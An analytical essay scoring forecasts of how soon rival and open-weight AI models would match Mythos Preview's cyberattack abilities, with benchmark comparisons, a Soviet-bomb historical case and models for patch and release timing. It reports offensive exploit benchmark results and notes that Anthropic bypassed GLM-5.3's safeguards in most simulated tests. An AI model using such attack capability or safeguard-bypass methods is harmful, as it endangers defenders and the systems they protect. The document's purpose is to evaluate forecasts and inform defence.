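April is a reasonable parity date for a company with a poorly defended network, because from then on a second developer's model could sometimes complete an attack like the one in UK AISI's simulation. July is a better date for when another company equalled the model that Anthropic's partners had. Both are well before the earliest date in Graham's forecast.

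On the most generous reading of the forecast, "other AI companies" means at least two. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that, by October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten attack scenarios from the security company Irregular and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had completed 12 of 12, though the tests were not identical. If Google was the second company to match Mythos, it may have done so close to the day Graham's window opened. But a security team that read the forecast in April would have expected at least six months to pass before anyone else released such a model.

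How serious Graham's error was depends on how likely he thought it was that the match would come between six and 18 months. If he meant an 80 per cent chance, a lognormal curve fitted to his range, as in the base-rate method, gives a 1 per cent chance of a match by the end of July, and he was badly overconfident. If he meant a 50 per cent chance, the curve gives 11 per cent, and he may just have been unlucky.

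### Stamos and the search for flaws

Stamos's six-month forecast applied only to finding flaws, where Mythos Preview's lead was much less clear. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, which was one sign of an advance. However, Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So part of the lead that Stamos expected open-weight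 models to close in six months may never have existed.

The first claims of a match came after about ten weeks. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert*, based partly on tests by the security company Semgrep, that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws. In *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), eWeek considered the evidence good enough for "a narrow claim around assisted security analysis" but not for broad parity with Mythos. CAISI's results also count against broad parity, because they put GLM-5.2 level with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

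Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 83.8 for Mythos 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points because the test contains 1,507 flaws, so the three results are statistically indistinguishable.

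CyberGym is also a poor test of Stamos's forecast. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of each flaw and has to make the program crash, though Axios describes CyberGym as a test of finding known flaws. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest possible score.

If GLM-5.3 was the first match, open-weight models caught up about 4.7 months after the Mythos announcement, close to Stamos's estimate of "something like six months". If GLM-5.2 was, his estimate was more than twice the actual wait. Either way, the evidence supports his warning that defenders had little time. His forecast deserves only modest credit, because in June Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to show a difference between models, which made a forecast of parity hard to get wrong.

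Stamos also expected that every ransomware group would be able to "find and weaponize bugs" once open-weight models had caught up. Weaponizing bugs requires exploits, and the rivals' progress on exploits is easier to measure.

### Kimi K3: well behind in July

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment based partly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 flaws that gives credit for partial progress. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports scores of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, 24.4 for GLM-5.2, and an average of 76.2 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level on any of the flaws, while the US models reached it on an average of 20.

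These results show how far Kimi K3 was behind the US frontier in July, but Amodei's forecast was about Mythos as it was in April. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, five fewer than the early version of Mythos Preview and 11.5 fewer than the latest US models. It did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February and averaged 16 steps. Measured from the release of that similarly capable US model, Kimi K3's lag was a little over five months.

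The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the two institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability relies on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3: did a Chinese model match Mythos?

Soon afterwards, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically on cyber tasks. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their results, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, appear below with Z.ai's own figures from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

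| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 runs (12%) | Preview: 56 of 410 runs (14%) |
| Anthropic's internal exploit test | Anthropic | 4% | Preview: 6% |
| ExploitBench, score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in a six-hour test | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

On Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, the two models are 1.5 percentage points apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points even if every run is treated as independent. This is a good match by the usual statistical standards. GLM-5.3 also outscored two other open-weight models on this internal test, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which both scored zero.

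Z.ai's results show a much larger gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos than Anthropic's do. This is surprising because a developer usually has a reason to make its own model look closer to the leader. One explanation is that Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which is stronger than Mythos Preview, though only modestly. Another is that the ExploitBench score includes partial progress, where Mythos may have a larger advantage than in complete exploits. Z.ai's score for Mythos 5 is close to the average that UK AISI and CAISI measured for leading US models, which suggests that Z.ai did not put Mythos 5 at a disadvantage.

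Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Tom's Hardware points out that it was calling for regulation and preparing to go public at the time. Its test may have been too hard to show all of Mythos's lead. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14 per cent of Anthropic's runs, while the leading US models reached the highest level on about half the flaws in the joint government tests. Either the newer US models are far better than Mythos Preview, or Anthropic used stricter conditions, under which both models mostly failed.

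Independent testers disagree too. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and put it around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before the weights were released in late August is late April, just after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months gives January or February, before Mythos.

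Irregular's tests support the longer lag. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios (23 per cent) at least once, which Irregular called its strongest result for an open-weight model. A scenario counted if any run succeeded, so the share of all runs that succeeded was probably lower. On an earlier edition of the same benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 per cent of its runs, according to Epoch AI. The scenarios may have changed since, but GLM-5.3 was probably still behind Mythos Preview on long attacks.

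There is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing single exploits, but only weak evidence that it did so at carrying out whole attacks. If single exploits are enough, the match came 3.8 months after Amodei's speech, sooner than the six to 12 months he had estimated. If the standard is whole attacks, GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview by early December.

### The forecasts in December 2026

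Only Stamos's target date has fully passed. Graham's and Amodei's forecast windows are open, and Sacks's is just opening. A forecast can fail before its window closes if another developer matched the capability before the window opened.

| Forecast | Window | Earliest plausible match | A stricter choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham | open until 7 October 2027 | GPT-5.5, April: too early | GPT-5.6 Sol, July: too early |
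| Stamos | passed about 7 October 2026 | GLM-5.2, June: early | GLM-5.3, August: roughly right |
| Amodei | open until 5 May 2027 | GLM-5.3, August: too early | no match yet |
| Sacks | December 2026 to March 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, autumn: too early | no match yet |

Sacks's estimate described the gap in June well, since it fits the six-month lag that CAISI found for GLM-5.2. As a forecast, it may have been too long. In Raschka's tracker, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out, so it had passed the public US frontier of June before Sacks's window began. But that frontier excludes Mythos 5, and six to nine months could still be right for capabilities on which Chinese models do worse than on public benchmarks.

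If GLM-5.3 does not count as a match for Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had matched it by early December. The base-rate curve with a median of seven months then gives a chance of just under 70 per cent that one will do so by 5 May 2027, when Amodei's window closes. That curve describes general capability, though. US limits on rented chips and Moonshot's decision to remove cyber material from its training data are reasons for a somewhat lower estimate.

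Matching Mythos Preview would also no longer mean matching the frontier. In December UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. UK AISI had spent five months preparing the test, and a model solved it on its first use. Amodei's prediction that Chinese models would "catch up" could therefore come true for the Mythos of April 2026 even as they fall further behind the newest US models.

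### Choosing the rival, the evidence and the threshold

The forecasters covered different rivals. A closed US competitor matched Mythos Preview within about three months, while the best open-weight model took almost five months to match it on some tests. Graham's range would have been a better forecast for open-weight models than for "other AI companies", which included the closest competitors. The difference between closed and open-weight models also matters to defenders, because Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of its simulated tests, while the same methods failed against its own protected models.

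Kimi K3's weak results in July suggested that fears of a rapid Chinese catch-up were overstated, but within weeks a different Chinese company released a model that came much closer to Mythos. Forecasters are less likely to miss a release like this if they follow several developers, including any that say they are training for the capability in question.

Graham's inside knowledge was mostly of Anthropic's own model, but knowledge of OpenAI's plans would have been more useful for predicting a rival's release date. Axios reported a similar OpenAI model in the same article as his forecast, but it added that report in an update, so Graham may not have known about it when he spoke. If a limited release counted as a match, a reader who thought Axios's unnamed source was 60 per cent likely to be right should have put the chance of a match within a few months at 60 per cent or more.

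There was no comparable information about Chinese developers. Stamos told Axios in June that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". If he was right, a Chinese developer may have reached parity earlier than any public release suggests.

None of the forecasters named a test that would settle the question, and a good one was hard to find on 7 April. Anthropic later said that no public exploit benchmark had been difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out later. But UK AISI's first evaluation soon provided a usable threshold: completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones over ten runs. By July the leading US models had passed this threshold, but Kimi K3 had not.

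## How other parity forecasts have fared

The Mythos forecasts mostly overestimated how long rivals would need to match the model, at least under looser definitions of a match. One model is too little evidence to show whether forecasters usually err in this direction. Older forecasts provide more evidence if we score them all by the same rules, since anyone who can choose the interpretation afterward can make almost any forecast look correct.

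### How to score a forecast

The scorer should first separate claims about the present from claims about the future. "China is two years behind" describes the lag on the day it was said, so we can check it against the best measurement for that day. If a reader assumed that the next capability would also take two years to match, and the speaker never said so, the reader is partly responsible for any error.

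The scorer then writes resolution criteria from the forecaster's own words, ideally before looking at the outcome. If the words allow two readings, it is best to score both.

For forecasts in the form of a range, the simplest check is coverage. If a forecaster gives many ranges and is 80 per cent sure of each, about 80 per cent of them should contain the true value. This check needs a lot of forecasts. Someone who gives five such ranges and is perfectly calibrated will still see three or fewer succeed 26 per cent of the time. Coverage also rewards uselessly wide ranges. The interval score corrects this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so a lower score is better:

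interval score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

Here α is the probability the forecaster gives to a result outside the range, so it is 0.2 for an 80 per cent range. If a match comes after four months, a range of 6 to 12 months scores 6 for its width plus 10 × 2 for missing by two months, or 26 in total. A range of 3 to 15 months includes the result, so it scores only its width, 12.

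For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Saying 90 per cent when the true chance is 70 per cent therefore adds 0.04 to the score on average.

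A forecast's score means little without a baseline. For time to parity, the natural baseline is a naive forecast that the lag will stay the same. In this invented example, the naive forecast uses the base-rate curve, which has a median of seven months, and the other forecaster expects rivals to catch up sooner.

| Capability | Deadline | Forecaster | Naive forecast | Matched in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
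| A | 6 months | 70% | 39% | no |
| B | 9 months | 80% | 68% | yes |
| C | 12 months | 90% | 84% | yes |
| **Brier score** | | **0.18** | **0.09** | |

The forecaster's score of 0.18 is better than 0.25 but about twice as high as the naive score, so any knowledge the forecaster had about rivals made the forecasts worse.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and its intelligence agencies then had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have one. This time-to-parity forecast had an unusually clear threshold, the explosion of a Soviet bomb.

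The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948), sent to President Truman, called it "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would complete its first bomb by mid-1950, but said "the most probable date is believed to be mid-1953". On 1 July 1949 a joint committee of the CIA, the State Department, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission reached the same conclusion. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, the committee's only change was to add that the earliest possible date was mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one method to produce bomb fuel. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, eight weeks after the committee's estimate.

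Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the estimates back to 1946:

| Estimate | Date it gave for the first bomb | Months after the actual test |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, October 1946 | some time between 1950 and 1953 | 4 to 52 |
| CIA, December 1947 | almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | at least 16, probably over 40 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | by January 1951 | 16 |
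| CIA, July 1948, and joint committee, July 1949 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 and 46 |

The first American estimate was the least inaccurate. Steury writes that the projections "became more precise but less accurate" with further analysis. The public heard similar estimates. *RUSSIA CANNOT MAKE ATOMIC BOMBS UNTIL 1952, IS CLAIM*, a newspaper report of 1 August 1949 held in Papers Past, quoted the *New York Times* as saying that, in the best-informed opinion, Russia would need at least seven years from August 1945.

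Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told a committee of Congress that October that the estimate was off by only "a few months". That was true only if counted from mid-1950, the earliest date the estimate considered possible. The committee's chairman then read out the estimate's most probable date, mid-1953, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), a memorandum from the same month, also compared the explosion with the mid-1950 date alone. A scorer who had fixed the criteria beforehand would have used the most probable date, which implied a lag of eight years. The true lag was four years and six weeks.

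The estimate also does badly when scored as a probability: if "remotely possible" meant a 5 per cent chance of a bomb by mid-1950, its Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

#### Why the estimate was wrong

The analysts' most important assumption was that the Soviet Union would be short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the high-grade ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Western analysts did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable low-grade deposits in the Urals.

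The CIA's analysts had evidence against the assumption that the Soviets were short of uranium ore. From late 1946, a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States produced only three to five tons of such calcium a year. The analysts noted that a project of this size would need more ore than they believed the Soviets had, but they gave more weight to the geological evidence than to the shipments.

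Better evidence in 1949 did not change the date either. A covering note from the State Department describes the July estimate as the first to support earlier educated guesses with reliable intelligence. The committee had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of two materials that can control the reaction in a plutonium-producing reactor. It had "not even low grade rumors" about graphite, the other material. The note did not rule out a graphite reactor, and mid-1950 remained the earliest date. In October the CIA concluded that the Soviets must have been running a plutonium-producing reactor since about October 1948, nine months before the committee finished its estimate.

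The note also explains that the committee assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly, because military planners used the estimates and preferred to be safe. Although this assumption deliberately made the estimated date earlier, it was still almost four years too late.

Steury argues that the analysts fitted scattered facts to the timetable of the American project and so left out the advantages of coming second. The Soviets had help from captured German scientists, spies inside the American project and information the Americans had published. Above all, they knew that a bomb would work. Cottier makes the same point about the developers who followed GPT-3. Espionage explains only part of the error. Burr estimates that it saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it their first test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still 22 to 34 months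 before the date the analysts considered most probable.

A simple rule would have predicted the Soviet bomb test much better than the experts did. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, only four months after the actual Soviet test. The CIA made this calculation and presented the result as "the absolute lower limit", a worst case. The rule's accuracy was partly luck, because it started from an underestimate of Soviet progress. Still, it was a reasonable naive forecast, and the analysts' reasons for expecting a slower project made their estimate worse.

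The estimate could also have seemed right for longer. The Soviet government kept the test secret and did not admit to it even after Truman announced it. The Americans knew because an Air Force weather plane had collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events. Northrup and Rock, in an account of the detection, note that the system was operating two years before the earliest date anyone expected a test. According to Burr, CIA analysts issued a paper on 20 September, three weeks after the test, that repeated the mid-1953 date. Checking a forecast about secret work depends on someone looking for the result, as DeepMind's year with an unannounced Gopher also showed.

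### Forecasts about AI

The AI forecasts of 2023 and 2024 are harder to score. None included a probability or specified a test, so the Brier score does not apply, and the scorer has to supply many of the resolution criteria.

#### Anthropic's pitch to investors, 2023

While trying to raise money in early 2023, Anthropic predicted in a presentation to investors that those who trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to AIwire (2023), which cites documents that TechCrunch obtained.

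If "catch up" means matching what those models could do, the prediction is failing. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed its ECI score in April 2026. In Raschka's tracker, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, within 64 days.

If it means matching the leaders' newest models, the prediction is still open, because the "subsequent cycles" have barely begun. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index. The word "anyone" is also ambiguous, since it may include the other leading companies or only newcomers. DeepSeek, a newcomer founded in 2023 after this presentation became public, has come close to the leaders but has not matched them in all areas.

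The prediction also has no closing date. Events can refute a claim that nobody will ever catch up, but they can never confirm it.

#### Sam Altman in India, 2023

In June 2023 Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in India, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether an Indian team could build a substantial AI model. According to DailyAI, Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4). He added that it was Anandan's job to try anyway, and that he believed both.

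Anandan had asked about a small team with about $10 million, but Zee News quoted the question without the budget. Many people took the answer as a verdict on India, and the head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra replied on social media, "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED".

The remark is much harder to refute when the $10 million budget is included. DeepSeek is the usual counterexample, because it put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so DeepSeek had more than $10 million to spend. In February 2025, just after DeepSeek had released R1, Altman returned to India and said that his remark had perhaps been "taken out of context". According to Storyboard18, he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pretrained models.

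Altman's remark cannot be scored because he gave no date and did not define "compete". The definition matters because Cottier had estimated in 2022 that $10 million was enough for a small, experienced team to build an equivalent of GPT-3. When Altman spoke, a team with that budget could already match GPT-3, which was three years old, but probably not GPT-4.

#### Eric Schmidt on China, 2024

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two to three years ahead of China in AI. By the end of that year, he said that China had caught up remarkably quickly.

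His first statement described the existing lag, and probably overstated it even then. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2, released that same month, roughly matched GPT-4 after 14 months. Benchmarks can make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is, but lags measured on private tests have tended to be only a few months longer, not a year or more.

Read as a forecast, Schmidt's statement implies that China would match the US frontier of May 2024 between May 2026 and May 2027. The best US model that month was arguably GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V3 came within two points of it in SemiAnalysis's comparison seven months later, in December 2024. The naive forecast that the lag would stay at 14 months gives July 2025, which was seven months too late, while Schmidt's range was 17 to 29 months too late. Schmidt may have meant chips, talent and investment as well as models, in which case no benchmark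 can show whether he was right.

#### Epoch AI on Llama 4, 2024

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by about a year and thought the lag might shorten in 2025. Its main reason was that Meta planned to train Llama 4 with far more computation than Llama 3.1 and, presumably, to publish the weights.

The lag did shorten by most measures. Open models took about 16 months to match GPT-4. On the ECI, they took 9.4 months to match o3 and 8.4 months to match GPT-5, both from 2025. But this was mostly because of Chinese developers, not Llama 4. Meta published two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 and held back the largest.

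The forecast's condition was not met, so a strict scorer would call it void, but a lenient one would call it right because the lag moved in the predicted direction. Either way, it is poor evidence that the forecasters understood what would drive the lag. It also shows the risk of tying a forecast about a whole group to one company's plans.

#### Nathan Lambert on open-weight models, 2026

In the week of the Mythos announcement, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued against restricting them in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He described a delay of 6 to 18 months between when a capability appears in a closed laboratory and when an open model reproduces it. Logan Graham gave the same range for "other AI companies", but Lambert applied it to open-model developers, a slower group.

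Applied to Mythos, his range puts an open-weight match between October 2026 and October 2027. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the range was slightly too late for writing single exploits, but it may still prove right for carrying out whole attacks.

Lambert also predicted that the best open-weight models would fall behind in overall capability "in the near future", but he gave no date, so nobody can say when that prediction has failed. His distinction between fields is more useful. He was much more optimistic about open models keeping up in narrow areas of programming, because developers can learn a lot from public code, but he did not know how much expert knowledge had gone into Mythos's hacking skills. GLM-5.3's mixed results fit this view fairly well.

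### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms should be a better source than speeches, but they appear to have resolved few questions specifically about open-weight or Chinese parity, too few so far to form a track record. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities for questions with written resolution criteria. On Manifold, they bet play money on the answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records. The well-known questions on these platforms tend to be about when any developer will first reach some level, not how long the next one will take.

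As more parity questions resolve, scorers should count the earlier probabilities as well as the final one. Suppose a market puts the chance of a match at 30 per cent for five months, then at 95 per cent in the sixth because the rival has announced its model, and the rival then matches the capability. The final forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025, while the average over all six months is 0.41. The earlier forecasts matter because a security team that had to plan in the first month would have had only the 30 per cent figure to rely on.

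### Which way the errors run

Most of the forecasts that can be scored allowed too much time. The 1949 estimate was too long by a factor of almost two, and Schmidt's by a factor of three to five. The period Graham forecast began after OpenAI had caught up. The Doubleword post allowed too little time when it projected open-weight parity for 3 December 2026, but its author did not take the date seriously.

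This record has only three independent cases: the Soviet bomb, the US frontier of May 2024, and Mythos. The Mythos forecasts all concern one model, so they count as roughly one case. If forecasts were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the time to parity, all three cases would be overestimates by chance one time in eight.

The sample is also biased toward failures, because people remember and repeat forecasts that failed embarrassingly, while historians rarely write about intelligence estimates that were about right. Scoring forecasts early adds to this bias. A forecast of a five-year lag has failed if a rival catches up in the second year, but if no rival has caught up by then, it can't be scored yet. An early count therefore includes the long forecasts that were too long and leaves out the ones that will turn out to be correct.

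Even so, there is a plausible reason for forecasts to run too long. The 1949 analysts underrated a rival whose work they could not see and who knew that a bomb was possible. An AI forecaster can easily overlook the same two things, a rival's hidden work and the advantage of knowing that a capability is achievable. The record supports checking long forecasts for these mistakes, but it is too thin to justify shortening every forecast by a fixed factor.

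### Forecasts still open

Several dated forecasts will add to the record over the next few years. Graham's and Amodei's windows close in 2027, and others run longer:

| Forecast | What it predicts | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Saagar Pateder | an open model at the level of Claude Fable 5 that runs in 16 GB of memory | early 2029 |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | China catches up with the United States in three to five years | early 2031 |
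| Justin Lin, Alibaba | less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic in three to five years | early 2031 |

Pateder forecasts that a model running in 16 GB of memory will reach Fable 5 level by 2029, a little over two and a half years after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. At half a byte per parameter, 16 GB holds at most 32 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory. Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on consumer hardware are up to a year behind the frontier. A naive forecast based on that lag is a match by about mid-2027, well over a year before Pateder's deadline. But consumer hardware can have more than 16 GB, and small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Someone also has to decide before 2029 which test defines "Fable 5 level".

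Yao did not define "catch up", but his forecast would be wrong if China caught up before early 2029 or was still behind in early 2031.

Lin's forecast is the only one of the three with a probability. Reading it as 20 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.04 if no Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic by early 2031, and 0.64 if one does.

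## Acting on an uncertain lag

At least three kinds of decision depend on a time-to-parity forecast, and each depends on a different lag. When a company restricts a dangerous model, its partners need to know how long they have to repair their software, and the company has to decide how long to withhold the model from everyone else. A company or government that wants to slow AI development has to judge how much it can slow down before a rival takes the lead.

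### Repairing software before rivals catch up

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its spread to everyone else. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner would rather use the buffer than try to keep a capability out of the wrong hands forever, because any fixed level of performance quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling the spread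 of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urged governments to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

Many of the preparations don't involve AI. Toner's examples include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about new threats, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Society can also lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or forecasting a dangerous capability earlier. But she warns that the buffer may still be too short, and a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

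For software repairs, the relevant lag runs from the day defenders can start work to the day attackers can use an equally capable model. Most attackers can't use one until an open-weight model matches the capability, because developers of closed models can refuse them access. Attackers with little money may have to wait longer. Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects that a model the size of Claude Mythos would need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day.

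#### What Project Glasswing did with the time

Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Verifying flaws, reporting them and writing fixes now took longer than finding them.

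The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Anthropic had by then disclosed 1,596 of the flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed repairs for only 97. At that pace, repairing all 1,596 would take about two years. The pace may well have increased later, since many maintainers had probably only just received their reports. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost nothing had been repaired and objected that Anthropic withheld the details, which made its claims hard to check. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.

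The programme later added about 150 organisations, and Anthropic planned to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes deployed. Deployment matters because attackers can work out a flaw from its published fix.

#### How long a repair programme can take

Suppose that a security team starts a nine-month repair programme on the day a leader announces a new hacking capability. We can use the lognormal curve from the base-rate method, with a median time to parity of seven months and a spread of 0.541:

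chance of finishing before parity = 1 − Φ(ln(9 / 7) / 0.541) = 32 per cent

To be 80 per cent sure of finishing first, the team has to choose a date with only a 20 per cent chance that parity comes earlier. On a bell curve, that point is 0.84 standard deviations below the middle:

7 × e^(−0.84 × 0.541) = 4.4 months

The team may also be wrong about the median:

| Length of programme | Median lag of 5 months | Median lag of 7 months | Median lag of 9 months |
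|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 59% | 80% | 91% |
| 6 months | 37% | 61% | 77% |
| 9 months | 14% | 32% | 50% |

If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos at writing single exploits, an open-weight model reached that level about 4.7 months after the Mythos announcement. A team that had planned for 4.4 months would have finished just in time, while a team on a nine-month programme would have had more than four months to go.

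If the estimated lag is too long, attackers get the capability while systems are still vulnerable. If it is too short, the team spends more than necessary and may install hurried repairs that break working systems. The right level of confidence depends on how these costs compare. If each month of exposure costs e and each month of unnecessary haste costs h, the total expected cost is lowest when:

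chance that parity comes first = h / (h + e)

The 80 per cent target is therefore right when a month of exposure is four times as bad as a month of haste. For a hospital or power company, exposure might be 19 times as bad. The acceptable chance of exposure then falls from 20 to 5 per cent, and the deadline falls to 2.9 months.

Repairs can also take longer than planned. If 4.4 months is only the median repair time, and the repair time is as uncertain as the time to parity, the chance of finishing repairs before parity falls from 80 per cent to just over 70 per cent.

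Even an unfinished programme provides some protection. A team that works steadily through the nine-month programme will, on average, have completed about three-quarters of the repairs when parity arrives or the programme ends, whichever comes first. It should therefore start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

### Withholding a model

A company that withholds a model from the public keeps it from attackers but also from most defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that the effect depends on which of these groups finds a substitute sooner. He distinguishes three times that a single parity estimate can confuse:

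- the release lag between two comparable models
- the time a particular group needs to obtain an adequate substitute by any route, including theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and foreign models
- the time defenders need to turn access to a model into working protection.

A state intelligence agency might steal a model's weights months before any rival releases an equally capable model. A small hospital might lack the hardware or staff to use the rival's model until long after its release. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

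#### The model and its results

Commey compares four policies for a model that can be used for both attack and defence: keeping access controlled, giving selected defenders early access before a public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. He assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each have a constant chance per month of finding a substitute. In his illustrative baseline, attackers need 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After a year without a release, 61 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. An immediate release would also give access to the 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders who would otherwise still lack one after a year.

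This does not settle whether to release the model. Opportunistic attackers, who cannot find a substitute, gain almost the full capability from a public release. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, and nobody can recall published weights.

For early access to give defenders a head start, they must put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, and the period of early access lasts τ years:

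chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline rates are 2.5 for defenders, an average of 4.8 months, and 0.95 for attackers. The table also shows the effect of doubling the defenders' speed:

| Early access | Average time to protection | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 months | 60% |
| 12 months | 4.8 months | 70% |
| no time limit | 4.8 months | 72% |
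| 6 months | 2.4 months | 80% |

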